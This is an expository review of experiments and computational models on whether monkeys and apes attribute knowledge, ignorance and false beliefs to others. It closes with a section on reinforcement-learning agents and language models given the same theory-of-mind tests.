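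Jonathan Phillips and colleagues make a related argument in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief, in people as well as animals. To treat someone as knowing where the fruit is, an animal needs only its own picture of the world and a record of which parts the other shares. To attribute a false belief, it needs a second picture, kept separate from its own. Young children attribute knowledge before they attribute belief, and adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone believes. In *Actual Knowledge*, their reply to commentators, they add that the ability to attribute knowledge probably evolved for learning from others, not for predicting them.

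The two proposals differ over individuals who know more than the animal does. Martin and Santos define an awareness relation as containing information that the animal already has. Phillips and colleagues think an animal can represent another as knowing where the food is without knowing this itself, an ability it needs when choosing whose advice to follow. The dogs' preference for the adviser who could have seen the food being hidden fits this proposal and a rule about where people stand equally well.

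The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly describe a "minimal theory of mind", which can track some false beliefs using a simpler state they call registration. A person registers an object at the place where he last encountered it. An animal with a minimal theory of mind expects him to act as if the object were there, whether or not it is. Registration connects a person, an object and a place, but leaves out how the person thinks of the object. The animal should therefore fail to predict what he will do when he is mistaken about an object's identity.

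Suppose a man sees a red ball roll behind a screen and a blue ball roll out and into a box. He does not realise that they are one ball painted in two colours, so if asked for the red ball, he will look behind the screen. An animal that knows there is only one ball and tracks registration should expect him to look in the box, because he last encountered the ball there.

Registration is very close to the rule that people search for an object where they last saw it. The main difference is that registration is meant to be an intervening variable. The table shows where an animal should expect a person to search in three situations, according to each account.

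| Account | The person saw everything | The object moved out and back unseen | The object moved to a new place unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: people search where they last saw a thing | Right place | Right place | Old place |
| Full theory of mind | Right place | Right place | Old place |
| Minimal theory of mind | Right place | Right place | Old place |
| Knowledge and ignorance, without belief | Right place | Right place | No particular reason to go to the right place |
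| Awareness relations | Right place | No expectation | No expectation |
| Knowledge as more basic than belief | Right place | No expectation | No expectation |

The middle situation is the most informative. If a person sees fruit go into a box, and it comes out and goes back in while he isn't looking, he is still right about where it is. Most people would expect him to look in the box, but on the last two accounts an animal should no longer expect this.

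Researchers had already seen something like this in chimpanzees. In Kaminski and colleagues' 2008 competitive game, an experimenter sometimes lifted the food and put it straight back under the same bucket while the rival could not see. The rival still had a correct belief about where the food was, but the chimpanzees behaved as if it did not.

### The fruit that came back

Horschler, Santos and MacLean tested the middle situation in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?*, using free-ranging rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. An experimenter knelt behind a small stage with a box at each end and watched a plastic lemon slide into one of them. He then raised a screen that blocked his view but not the monkey's. In one condition, the lemon slid out of its box and back in. In the other, the box flipped open and shut while the lemon stayed where it was.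 The experimenter then lowered the screen and reached into either the box with the lemon or the empty one, and a camera recorded how long the monkey looked during the next ten seconds.

In the first experiment, the lemon moved towards the middle of the stage, where the experimenter knelt, while the box opened outwards. The moving lemon might therefore have drawn the monkeys' attention to the fact that he could not see. In the second experiment, the researchers reversed both directions and used an apple.

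| Experiment | What moved out of the experimenter's sight | Mean looking time, wrong reach | Mean looking time, right reach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (144 monkeys) | Lemon | 3.54 s | 3.64 s | 0.68 |
| 1 | Box | 3.19 s | 2.32 s | 0.04 |
| 2 (199 monkeys) | Apple | 3.63 s | 3.62 s | 0.60 |
| 2 | Box | 3.65 s | 2.36 s | < 0.001 |

The monkeys expected the experimenter to reach correctly after the box had moved, but not after the fruit had moved. The argument depends on whether the effect of a wrong reach differed between these two conditions. Horschler and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.32), but a significant one in the larger second experiment (p = 0.04).

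The result counts against the idea that monkeys use the rule that people search where they last saw a thing. A monkey with that rule would have expected the experimenter to reach correctly in both conditions. The result also counts against the view that monkeys represent knowledge and ignorance, since the experimenter still knew where the fruit was.

Phillips and colleagues interpret the result differently. Philosophers have long argued that someone who is right only by luck lacks knowledge. An experimenter who did not see the fruit move away and return is right about its location only by luck, so a monkey that attributes knowledge would have reason to stop attributing it to the experimenter.

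In 2021 Horschler's group followed this up by changing the hidden object while the experimenter could not see it. The monkeys lost their expectation when the object changed size and shape, but kept it when the object changed colour. Neither change affects what the experimenter knows about the object's location, so an animal with a concept of knowledge would probably treat them the same way. The monkeys seem to be using a shortcut that certain physical changes disrupt.

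A critic can restate the shortcut as the behavioural rule that people reach for a thing where it is unless it has moved or changed shape since they last had a clear line of sight to it. This rule accounts for all the rhesus results without reference to awareness. Horschler and colleagues admit that such explanations are difficult to exclude, though they favour a mentalistic one. The rule is more elaborate than the usual one, and nobody proposed it before seeing the data, whereas the awareness account predicted the lemon result in advance.

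### A box that never held the apple

A monkey that looks equally long at two outcomes might have no idea what a mistaken person will do, or it might think that he could go to either box. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a third box, behind a dividing wall, which never held the apple. A monkey that thinks the person could go to either of the other two boxes should be surprised if he reaches into the third.

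In the first study, with 148 monkeys, the experimenter saw the apple move from one box to another but did not see it move back. The monkeys looked for about the same time whether he then reached into the box where he had last seen it, the box where it was, or a third box. He had been staring at the third box while his view of the others was blocked, so the monkeys might have thought he was interested in it. In the second study, with 121 monkeys, the third box flipped open beforehand to show him it was empty. The monkeys still showed no surprise when he reached into it.

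The third study tested whether 150 monkeys could follow events on the more complicated stage. This time the experimenter saw every movement of the apple. The monkeys now looked longer when he reached into the wrong box or the third box than when he reached into the right one.

Royka and colleagues conclude that once something changes out of a person's sight, monkeys drop everything they had registered about what that person was aware of. This would explain why the monkeys were not surprised even when the person reached into a box he had seen was empty. The conclusion rests on two null results, and the researchers analysed the three studies separately instead of testing the difference between them. The third study also had no screen to distract the monkeys. But a screen is unlikely to explain the failures, because monkeys in the 2019 experiments kept their expectation despite one when only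 the box had moved.

This makes the apes' success in the films harder to interpret. Royka and colleagues suggest that looking ahead may not amount to a prediction. A memory of where the man last saw the stone might draw an ape's eyes to a box without creating an expectation that later events could violate. If so, the difference may come from the method rather than the species. In support of this idea, Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaques also tend to look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. The tendency disappeared when the researchers silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

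The ability to predict someone who has seen everything seems to be widespread among macaques. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) gave the same tests to 60 male rhesus macaques, which have steep hierarchies and fight often, and 40 male Barbary macaques, which are more tolerant. In the knowledge test, a person watched a fruit slide into a box and then reached into that box or an empty one. The two species did similarly well, so this skill does not seem to depend on a competitive or a tolerant social life. The researchers call the skill knowledge attribution, but the person in their test saw everything, so a monkey could pass using only an awareness relation. They did not test false belief.

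### Bonobos that point

Martin and Santos identified a weakness in most experiments on ignorance. A subordinate chimpanzee that goes for food its rival has not seen may represent the rival as ignorant, or may just fail to represent it as aware. Either way, the chimpanzee avoids food the rival knows about and is free to take the rest. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) looked for a case in which an animal must act because another is ignorant.

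Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each sat across a table from a partner and watched a second experimenter hide food under one of three cups. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it. In practice trials, the partner watched the hiding and always found the food. In test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding. It had a window in half of these trials and was solid in the others. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and asked aloud where the food was.

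Each bonobo had 24 trials with the window and 24 with the solid barrier. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times higher after the solid barrier than after the window (p = 0.004), and the bonobos also pointed sooner (p = 0.005). They pointed to the right cup far more often than chance in both conditions. Townrow and Krupenye preregistered the design and predictions. In an extra test, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was present than when nobody was there, so he was not simply reaching for the food.

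The bonobo experiment tested only three animals. Catherine Crockford, who has studied how wild chimpanzees warn each other of danger, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect, and called the study a "valuable contribution" to the debate. Her group reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees call more about a nearby snake when their companions have not noticed it. Fear or the companions' behaviour could have influenced those calls, and the bonobo experiment removed both influences.

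Townrow and Krupenye argue that the bonobos identified a gap between what they knew and what their partner knew, which an awareness relation cannot represent. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, disagree. They imagine a prisoner who sees the key to their chains lying just outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner doesn't know what the stranger knows, but will still bang on the window and point to the key, because pointing might help. A bonobo might likewise point whenever it has no reason to expect its partner to find the food, and stop only when it represents the partner as aware of where the food is.

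Townrow and Krupenye tried to answer this in advance. The bonobos rarely pointed in practice trials, so they did not seem to have a high default rate of pointing that the partner's awareness then reduced. But the partner watched the hiding in every practice trial, so an animal that attributes only awareness should also have pointed rarely. The practice trials therefore cannot show how often a bonobo points by default, when it has no information about its partner.

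Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that the bonobos had learned from rewards. On this account, practice taught them that they got the food without pointing when the partner watched the hiding, and the trials with a window were nearly the same. When a solid barrier had blocked the partner's view, a partner guessing among three cups would find the food a third of the time, so pointing made a reward more likely. Tauzin and colleagues had earlier given apes a task with no such practice, and the apes did not adjust their pointing to what their partner knew. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos improved during the test, which counts against learning during the test but not against habits formed earlier.

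Royka and Santos propose testing whether bonobos make definite predictions about ignorant individuals. If a person does not know which of fifty places holds the food, an animal that understands ignorance should expect him to look for information, and should be surprised if he finds the food on his first try. An animal that has merely stopped attributing awareness to him should not be surprised by anything he does.

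In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) accept that their experiment alone cannot exclude this reading, and they endorse the proposed tests. They still prefer their own interpretation because apes have passed false-belief tests, and understanding a false belief also requires representing a view that differs from reality. They suggest that monkeys may attribute only awareness, that apes may also track ignorance and simple beliefs, and that perhaps only humans can track beliefs about identity or how things look from another's viewpoint.

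This would account for much of the pattern, but researchers have mostly tested monkeys and apes with different methods. Horschler and colleagues recommended running their moving-fruit experiment on great apes. If apes have the richer capacity, they should still expect the person to reach correctly after the fruit has come out and gone back. One reason to doubt that they would is that chimpanzees misjudged their rival after an experimenter lifted the food and put it back.

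## What does fitting rival models to the same data settle?

Most experiments on apes and monkeys test only the direction of the animals' preference, for example whether a chimpanzee takes the hidden fruit more often than the visible one. A full theory of mind, an awareness relation and a rule about lines of gaze often predict the same direction, but they may predict preferences of different strengths. A model comparison can use this difference because it also takes account of the animals that chose the other option.

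### Scoring one experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, 24 chimpanzees each choose once between two pieces of fruit, only one of which a dominant rival can see. Sixteen take the piece the rival cannot see. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 15 per cent of such experiments, so a significance test would not rule it out.

The researcher compares three models of the result. In the rule model, the chimpanzees follow a rule that ignores the rival's view, such as "take the piece you notice first", and each has a 50 per cent chance of taking the hidden piece. In the strong theory-of-mind model, they nearly always act on what the rival can see, so the chance is 95 per cent. In the fitted model, the chance can take any value, and the researcher chooses the one that fits the data best, which is 16 out of 24, or about 67 per cent.

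The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the results that actually occurred. If the model gives each animal a probability p of taking the hidden piece, and k of n animals take it, then

log-likelihood = k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers use logarithms because the probabilities themselves are tiny. The scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. If one model scores 1 point more than another, it gave the results a probability about 2.7 times as high.

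| Model | Chance of taking the hidden piece | Log-likelihood | After the BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores the rival's view | 50% | −16.6 | −16.6 |
| Strong theory of mind | 95% | −24.8 | −24.8 |
| Fitted rate | 67%, chosen to fit | −15.3 | −16.9 |

The fitted model was bound to do at least as well as the other two before the penalty, since 50 and 95 per cent are among the rates it could have taken. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corrects for this by subtracting half of ln(n) for each number the researcher fitted. With 24 animals that is 1.6 points. (Researchers usually multiply the penalised score by −2 and call the result the BIC, so in published tables a lower value is better.)

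The rule now leads the fitted model by 0.2 points, so it predicted the results only about 1.3 times as well. Which model leads depends partly on the penalty. The Akaike information criterion, another common penalty, subtracts 1 point for each fitted number and would put the fitted model ahead at −16.3. A third method averages the likelihood over every rate the model allows, instead of using only the best one. The fitted model then scores −16.7, just behind the rule, if all rates from 0 to 100 per cent were equally plausible beforehand. It scores −16.1, ahead of the rule, if the theory behind it allowed only rates above 50 per cent. One experiment of this size can't separate the two models. If 64 of 96 chimpanzees took the hidden piece, the same proportion as before, the fitted model would lead by 3.2 points after the BIC penalty and would have predicted the results about 23 times as well.

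The strong theory-of-mind model comes last, although it predicted the direction correctly. Compared with the rule, it gains 0.64 points for every chimpanzee that takes the hidden piece and loses 2.30 for every one that doesn't, so it would overtake the rule only if at least 19 of the 24 chimpanzees took the hidden piece.

A rule that takes account of the rival's view, such as "avoid food in its line of gaze", might also predict 95 per cent. It would then get the same −24.8, another case of model mimicry.

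### Right direction, wrong size

Daniel Horschler, Marlene Berke, Laurie Santos and Julian Jara-Ettinger at Yale University have used this approach on published experiments about what primates understand of others' views. In *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking* (2022), they built computer models of several theories of how a primate works out what another individual can see. Models with a human-like theory of mind could account for the primates' behaviour, and so could models that attributed simpler mental states, but models that attributed no mental states could not.

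How much this counts against behavioural rules depends on which rules the non-mentalistic models contained. A model that ignores barriers would be easy to beat, but it would be much harder to beat the long rule about present and past lines of gaze, which reproduces what chimpanzees did in the contests over hidden fruit.

The group's longer paper, *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (2023), distinguishes between the mentalistic models. It compares theories of varying complexity with data from classic studies of whether primates can infer what others know from what those others see. The most human-like models got the direction of every result right but predicted implausibly large effects. Models of intermediate complexity fitted best. The human-like models could also fit if the primates used such human-like abilities only about a third of the time.

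The human-like models probably did well in 2022 and badly in 2023 because the later analysis gave more weight to the size of the effects. Like the 95 per cent model in the invented experiment, they lost because too many animals did the opposite of what they predicted. An experimenter who checked only the direction of the effects would have counted every result as a success for them.

Santos's group also produced the evidence for an intermediate theory, that monkeys have only awareness relations. The moving-fruit experiments found a situation in which the theories make different predictions about what monkeys expect, while the modelling found a difference in degree across situations where most of the theories make the same predictions.

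In September 2025 the group posted a revision of the paper under the title *What Primates Know About Other Minds and When They Use It*, with Berke as first author. The new title refers to both explanations that the 2023 analysis had not ruled out, a limit on what primates can represent and a limit on how often they do so.

### Weak ability or occasional use

The invented experiment shows why these two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a chimpanzee that uses its theory of mind takes the hidden piece 95 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't use it picks at random. If w is the share of choices on which the animals use it, the overall chance of taking the hidden piece is

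0.95 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

A model in which the animals use a strong ability on 37 per cent of occasions (w = 0.37) predicts that they will choose the hidden piece 67 per cent of the time. A model in which they always use a weaker ability can predict the same rate. Both models have one fitted number, so their scores are the same before and after any penalty.

Besides mindreading, the number w reflects everything that makes the animals' choices less consistent, including boredom, distraction, dislike of the food and failure to understand the apparatus. If a study finds that primates use a human-like ability a third of the time, they may be choosing when to use it, or experiments on captive animals may be obscuring it the other two-thirds of the time.

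More choices from each animal would help show whether some chimpanzees always use theory of mind or all have the same weak ability. Suppose the 24 chimpanzees chose ten times each. If 37 per cent of them always used theory of mind and the others always guessed, about eight should take the hidden piece nine or ten times. If all of them had the same weak ability, only two or three should do so. But if each chimpanzee switched between mindreading and guessing from one choice to the next, its record would look exactly like that of an animal with a weak ability, however many choices it made.

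Experimenters could separate these possibilities by changing the situation. If chimpanzees have a strong ability that they seldom use, better food or a more dangerous rival should raise their rate of correct choices towards 95 per cent. If the ability is weak, the rate should level off lower. Experimenters could also set a task that only the stronger ability can solve. Animals that sometimes use that ability should choose correctly more often than chance, while animals without it should choose at random.

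A preference like this is easy to miss. If the true rate is 67 per cent, an experimenter needs about 53 animals, on average, before the results are 20 times more probable under that rate than under guessing. The chimpanzees that chose at random in the follow-up to Karg's test of how food looks to a competitor may have lacked the ability, or may have used it too rarely for the experiment to detect.

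Publication bias makes it even harder to estimate how often animals use an ability. Imagine many experiments like the invented one, each with 24 chimpanzees that have a true chance of 60 per cent of taking the hidden piece. A two-tailed test reaches significance in the expected direction only when at least 18 of them (75 per cent) take it. If journals published only those experiments, the published rate would be at least 75 per cent, and a modeller would conclude that chimpanzees use their theory of mind at least 56 per cent of the time, when the correct figure would be 22 per cent.

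If the classic primate studies have this bias, the human-like models overestimated the true effects by even more than the comparison suggests. That would strengthen the case against constant use of a human-like theory of mind, but it would also lower the estimate of a third and might make models without any mental states plausible again. The bias could be in the opposite direction for studies in which monkeys failed, since journals have also published surprising failures.

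### Hide and seek against an algorithm

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, avoided the problem of published data by collecting their own, with hundreds of choices from each animal. They tested 39 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, rhesus macaques, lion-tailed macaques, sooty mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs. (The numbers they list for each species add up to 40, and the model comparison covers 35.)

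A familiar keeper hid a piece of food in one hand and a stone in the other, then held out both fists. If the animal touched the hand with the food, it got to eat the food. Otherwise the keeper pretended to eat it, chewing noisily and staring at the animal. A second experimenter typed each choice into a laptop, and a program selected the hand for the next piece. Each animal had twelve sessions, one a day, of up to 60 rounds each, with four sessions against each of three programs.

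The simplest program followed a sequence fixed in advance, which put the food in the same hand 65 per cent of the time. The other two tried to predict the animal's choice and put the food in the opposite hand. Neither favoured one hand for long, so the animal could not win by learning which hand held the food more often.

In a game like this, as the university course chapter *Reading Other Minds* explains, the best move for each player depends on what it thinks the other expects. Devaine and colleagues use a ladder of players called k-ToM, where ToM stands for theory of mind and k is the number of levels of "I think that you think" that the player can handle. All players on the ladder choose in the same way. A player looking for the food estimates the probability p that it is in the left hand, and then chooses the left hand with probability

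1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/β))

The temperature β sets how often the player departs from its best guess. If p is 0.8 and β is 0.3, the player chooses the left hand 88 per cent of the time. The levels differ only in how they calculate p.

A 0-ToM player attributes no mental states. It tracks how often its opponent has chosen each side recently, and gives more weight to recent choices. It stores its estimate as a number μ, which the function s(μ) = 1/(1 + exp(−μ)) turns into a probability, and after every round it updates the estimate:

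new μ = old μ + Σ × (a − s(old μ))

Here a is 1 if the opponent chose left and 0 if it chose right, and Σ is the player's uncertainty, which acts as its learning rate. Σ shrinks as evidence accumulates and grows with the volatility σ, the player's assumption about how quickly its opponent changes its habits:

new Σ = 1 / (1/(old Σ + σ) + s(old μ) × (1 − s(old μ)))

Suppose a 0-ToM program starts with μ at 0, Σ at 0.8 and σ at 0.2, and the animal chooses the left hand. The new Σ is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the new μ is 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The predicted probability that the animal will choose left next is now about 60 per cent, ignoring a small correction for uncertainty. If the animal chooses left again, this rises to about 67 per cent, and the program hides the food in the right hand.

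A 1-ToM player assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM player. It runs the calculation above from the opponent's side, using the opponent's past choices to estimate how volatile the opponent thinks the world is and how often it departs from its best guess. If the food has just been in the left hand several times, a 1-ToM program infers that the animal now expects it there and hides it in the right.

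A 2-ToM player assigns weights to the possibilities that its opponent is at level 0 or level 1, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and a 0-ToM opponent would choose left with probability 0.7 and a 1-ToM opponent with probability 0.4. If the opponent chooses left, the weight on level 0 rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20) = 0.64. Higher-level players do the same with more possible opponent levels.

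All these players have the same two adjustable parameters, volatility and temperature. A penalty based on the number of fitted parameters is therefore the same for a player that reasons about its opponent's beliefs as for one that only counts its opponent's choices. Researchers who want to favour the less sophisticated player have to do so on other grounds.

### Ten ways to learn

Devaine and colleagues fitted ten learning models to the animals' choices. Three of them have a competitive version, in which the animal thinks the keeper wants it to fail, and a cooperative version, in which it thinks the keeper wants it to succeed.

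| Learning model | How the animal chooses | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased Nash | At random, perhaps with a preference for one hand | No theory of mind |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | Repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not | No theory of mind |
| Reinforcement learning | Moves its value for the chosen hand part of the way towards the latest reward | No theory of mind |
| 0-ToM | Tracks how often the food has been in each hand | No theory of mind |
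| Influence learning (two versions) | Tracks the food, and adjusts for the effect of its own last choice on the keeper | Theory of mind |
| 1-ToM (two versions) | Treats the keeper as a 0-ToM player | Theory of mind |
| 2-ToM (two versions) | Treats the keeper as a 0-ToM or 1-ToM player | Theory of mind |

The animals beat the program with a fixed preference, so they understood the game, but they lost to both programs that tried to predict them. Human adults had beaten both in an earlier experiment by the same group. Species with larger brains did slightly worse overall than species with smaller ones.

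The researchers could not tell from the success rate alone how the animals were learning. In simulations, a 0-ToM player beats the fixed program and does worse as its opponent becomes more sophisticated. But a 1-ToM player that wrongly treats the keeper as cooperative also beats the fixed program and loses to the others. The researchers therefore needed the order of the choices as well as the number of correct ones.

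The researchers first measured how far each choice depended on both players' past choices. Most species tended to go where the food had recently been and to repeat their own recent choices. Humans suppressed their tendency to follow the food when they played against the 1-ToM program, which is the right response. None of the other species did this.

They then calculated the probability of each animal's choices under each learning model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values, and used the results to calculate the probability that the animal was using one of the theory-of-mind models. The species averages ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees. The best model among the apes was cooperative influence learning, with an estimated frequency of 50 per cent. The best among monkeys and lemurs were reinforcement learning (33 per cent) and win-stay/lose-switch (28 per cent).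 The earlier human players were mostly 2-ToM (59 per cent) or 1-ToM (26 per cent), and Devaine and colleagues found no strong evidence of either in any other species.

The cooperative version probably did best because the keepers fed these animals every day. An ape that expects its keeper to help has reason to choose the same hand again, so that the keeper will know where to put the food. The habit also explains why the animals with larger brains lost more often, since a program designed to outwit them can easily exploit it.

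### Brains, groups and seven species

Devaine and colleagues wanted to know why some species have more sophisticated social abilities than others. One hypothesis is that life in large groups favours these abilities, and another is that they depend on general brainpower. Across 130 primate species, brain volume and group size are correlated (r = 0.62), which makes the hypotheses hard to separate. Across the seven species in the experiment, the two measures are not reliably related (r = −0.37, p = 0.41).

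The theory-of-mind score rose with brain volume (r = 0.75, p = 0.03) but not with group size (r = −0.22, p = 0.69). The link with brain volume held when the researchers accounted for how closely the species are related, and when they used the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, instead of total volume.

However, the estimate is rough, because a correlation of 0.75 from seven species has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.96. The reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.05. Brain volume predicted the score only marginally better than group size did (p = 0.07). The three species with the largest brains are all apes, so the correlation largely reflects a difference between apes and other primates, which could have many causes.

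Better general learning ability could explain why some animals fitted the theory-of-mind models, but the researchers give several reasons to doubt this. All the animals met the same standard in training, and the species did not differ in how many past rounds influenced their choices. The animals that fitted the theory-of-mind models also won less often, whereas better general learners should win more often.

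### The models that nobody entered

Devaine and colleagues first confirmed that their method could tell the ten models apart, but this check covers only the models on the list. The animals' two main habits were to follow the food and to repeat their own choices, and none of the four models without theory of mind combines these habits. A formula from the researchers' preliminary analysis does, by predicting each choice from a weighted sum of both players' past choices. They used it to describe the data but did not include it in the comparison. They also report that such a formula can reproduce the behaviour of the k-ToM players with up to about 80 per cent accuracy.

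Influence learning, the model that did best among the apes, is also close to a behavioural rule. In outline, it updates the animal's estimate p that the food will be in the left hand as follows:

new p = old p + η × (a − old p) − adjustment for the animal's own last choice

Here *a* records where the food was, and η sets how quickly the animal learns. Without the adjustment, this is a simple way of tracking the food. In the cooperative version, the adjustment amounts to expecting a keeper who has just seen the animal choose the left hand to be more likely to use that hand. An animal could learn this as a fact about keepers without any idea of what they want or believe.

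Devaine and colleagues classify influence learning as a precursor of theory of mind because the adjustment depends on whether the keeper intends to help or to compete. But the modeller sets that intention in advance, and the modelled animal never infers it. If influence learning were classified as a behavioural rule instead, much of the evidence for theory of mind in apes would become evidence for behavioural rules. An inanimate control of the kind Heyes recommends would help here. The same program could put food in one of two drawers with no keeper present, and apes that still behaved like influence learners would probably not be reasoning about anybody's intentions.

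The ladder of recursion levels may also be the wrong measure. *What makes social abilities sophisticated* (2025), a commentary on the work of the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, argues that the evidence for explaining human social sophistication by ever more levels of recursion is weak. An ape could understand a good deal about what others see and want and still score zero on a scale that counts only how many levels of "I think that you think" it can follow. Researchers have since used the same kind of game to test language models.

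### Letting an optimiser choose the theory

One way to avoid a hand-picked list of theories is to have a program search for the best strategy. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, did this for a simulated observer that must predict where another individual, the actor, will look for an item. In their main example, the item goes into one of three boxes, and the actor sees this 20 per cent of the time. In 5 per cent of cases, the item then moves to a randomly chosen box, possibly the same one, without the actor seeing. An actor that saw the item hidden usually goes to the box where it last saw it, and one that saw nothing picks at random.

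The observer sees everything but can take in only a limited amount of information about the actor. It already knows where the item is, because it may want the item itself, and this knowledge does not count toward the limit. For a given limit, the program finds the encoding of events that gives the best predictions.

Recording only whether the actor knows where the item is takes about 0.70 bits of information per event on average, while recording which box the actor last saw it in takes about 1.04. The more detailed record gives better predictions mainly when the actor has a false belief, which happens in fewer than one case in a hundred here. With ten boxes, the detailed record takes about 1.39 bits, while the simple one still takes 0.70.

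Observers with little capacity therefore used a strategy that Quillien and Taylor-Davies call factive, because it records only whether the actor knows a given fact. It resembles an awareness relation, except that the observer expects an actor without the knowledge to pick any box. These observers predicted an informed actor correctly but made the same mistakes as rhesus monkeys. When the actor had a false belief, they had almost no preference among the boxes, including the one that had never held the item. When the item left its box and came back unseen by the actor, they stopped expecting the actor to look there. In this last case they did worse than an observer that ignored the actor and always bet on the item's real location.

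Observers with more capacity passed all the tests, but many did not always represent beliefs. When unseen moves were rare, these observers kept track of what the actor knew and represented a belief only when it was false or true by luck. This may explain why an animal with a strong ability would seldom use it, as the human-like models of 2023 require. Quillien and Taylor-Davies add that an animal capable of representing beliefs might fall back on the factive strategy when a task leaves it few spare resources. Their account therefore fits both an animal that cannot represent beliefs and one that can but saves effort by seldom doing so.

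They compared their model with primates only on the pattern of successes and failures, and did not fit it to the primates' choices. The match also depends on the simulated world. The factive strategy does best where unseen moves are rare and the actor often misses the hiding, but not where false beliefs are common or where the observer is penalised for keeping track of the item. The case would be stronger if field studies showed that macaques live in conditions that favour the factive strategy. The model also fails to reproduce the errors of young children, who expect a mistaken person to go straight to the item's real location.

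Quillien and Taylor-Davies predict that species able to process more information will show more signs of representing beliefs, even when they are closely related to species that show few. They suggest that this may be why apes have passed false-belief tests more often than monkeys. Testing the prediction would require giving many species the same task, as Devaine and colleagues did, but with a task in which tracking knowledge and tracking beliefs lead to different choices.

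## What happens when artificial agents are given the same tests?

Much of the dispute over chimpanzees concerns what they had learned before anyone tested them, which researchers can seldom find out. With an artificial agent, they can choose its experience and examine the network that controls its behaviour. Some have therefore studied artificial agents with tests and analyses developed for animals.

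### An agent in the food contest

In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) proposed putting artificial agents into the chimpanzees' contest over hidden food. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They reported that a simple "subordinate" agent had learned to go for food that a "dominant" agent could not see, but gave no success rates. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) published the full account in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

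The subordinate moved around a small grid. The dominant and one piece of food appeared at random places in the middle, and the dominant could see everything in the half of the grid it faced. The subordinate lost 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant could see and gained 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could not see. It also lost a tenth of a point for each step. A contest ended when the subordinate ate or after 100 steps, and training lasted 20 million steps.

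Labash and colleagues then tested the agents from every possible starting arrangement. The best agent ate the food 93 per cent of the time when the dominant could not see it, and left it alone 99 per cent of the time when the dominant could. This agent saw and moved relative to its own body, as an animal does. Agents that saw the grid as a map, or moved by compass direction, ate food the dominant could not see between 33 and 78 per cent of the time.

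In the program, the dominant could "see" the food if the food lay in its field of view. The dominant had no knowledge or wishes for the subordinate to attribute, so the subordinate could learn only a rule about which way the dominant faced and where the food lay. The agent therefore shows that reward alone can teach a network something like the rule critics attribute to chimpanzees. Like the Stress Model, it shows that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that animals use it.

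The agent also learned very differently from a chimpanzee, over at least 200,000 contests (twenty million steps, at no more than 100 per contest). A chimpanzee that competed for food ten times a day would need about 55 years to have as many. Aru and Vicente point out that the chimpanzees had learned about rank and rivals over many years of daily life, but they solved the task itself without any training on it. Labash and colleagues call their agent's ability "level 0" perspective-taking, meaning level I behaviour that appears only after extensive training. Their grid had no barriers, so they could not test whether the agent would respond correctly to a new opaque or transparent one.

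Two further results bear on how to interpret an animal's failure. Labash and colleagues trained a similar network only to report whether the dominant could see the food. With the map-like view, it passed 90 per cent accuracy within four rounds of training, while with the body-centred view it reached only about 83 per cent after twenty. Yet agents with the map-like view did worse when they had to get the food. The researchers also trained a simple decoder to detect, from each layer of the finished agents' networks, whether the dominant could see the food. The decoder was reliable for three of the four types of agent, although only one type performed well. An agent can therefore have the relevant information in its network and still fail to act on it, and an experimenter who recorded only its choices would miss this.

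### Same answers, same computation?

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. Their example is the mirror test, in which an individual with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children.

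Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over whether language models have a theory of mind comes from researchers answering different questions. Those who credit the models with one mostly cite correct answers, and those who deny it mostly cite errors that suggest a different computation. The dispute about animals has the same structure, since experiments on chimpanzees record their choices while the two camps disagree about the computation behind them.

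A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its training text may include many false-belief stories with their answers. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic, and the model gave the same answer even though Sam could now see the popcorn. It seems to have responded to the story's familiar pattern and missed the change.

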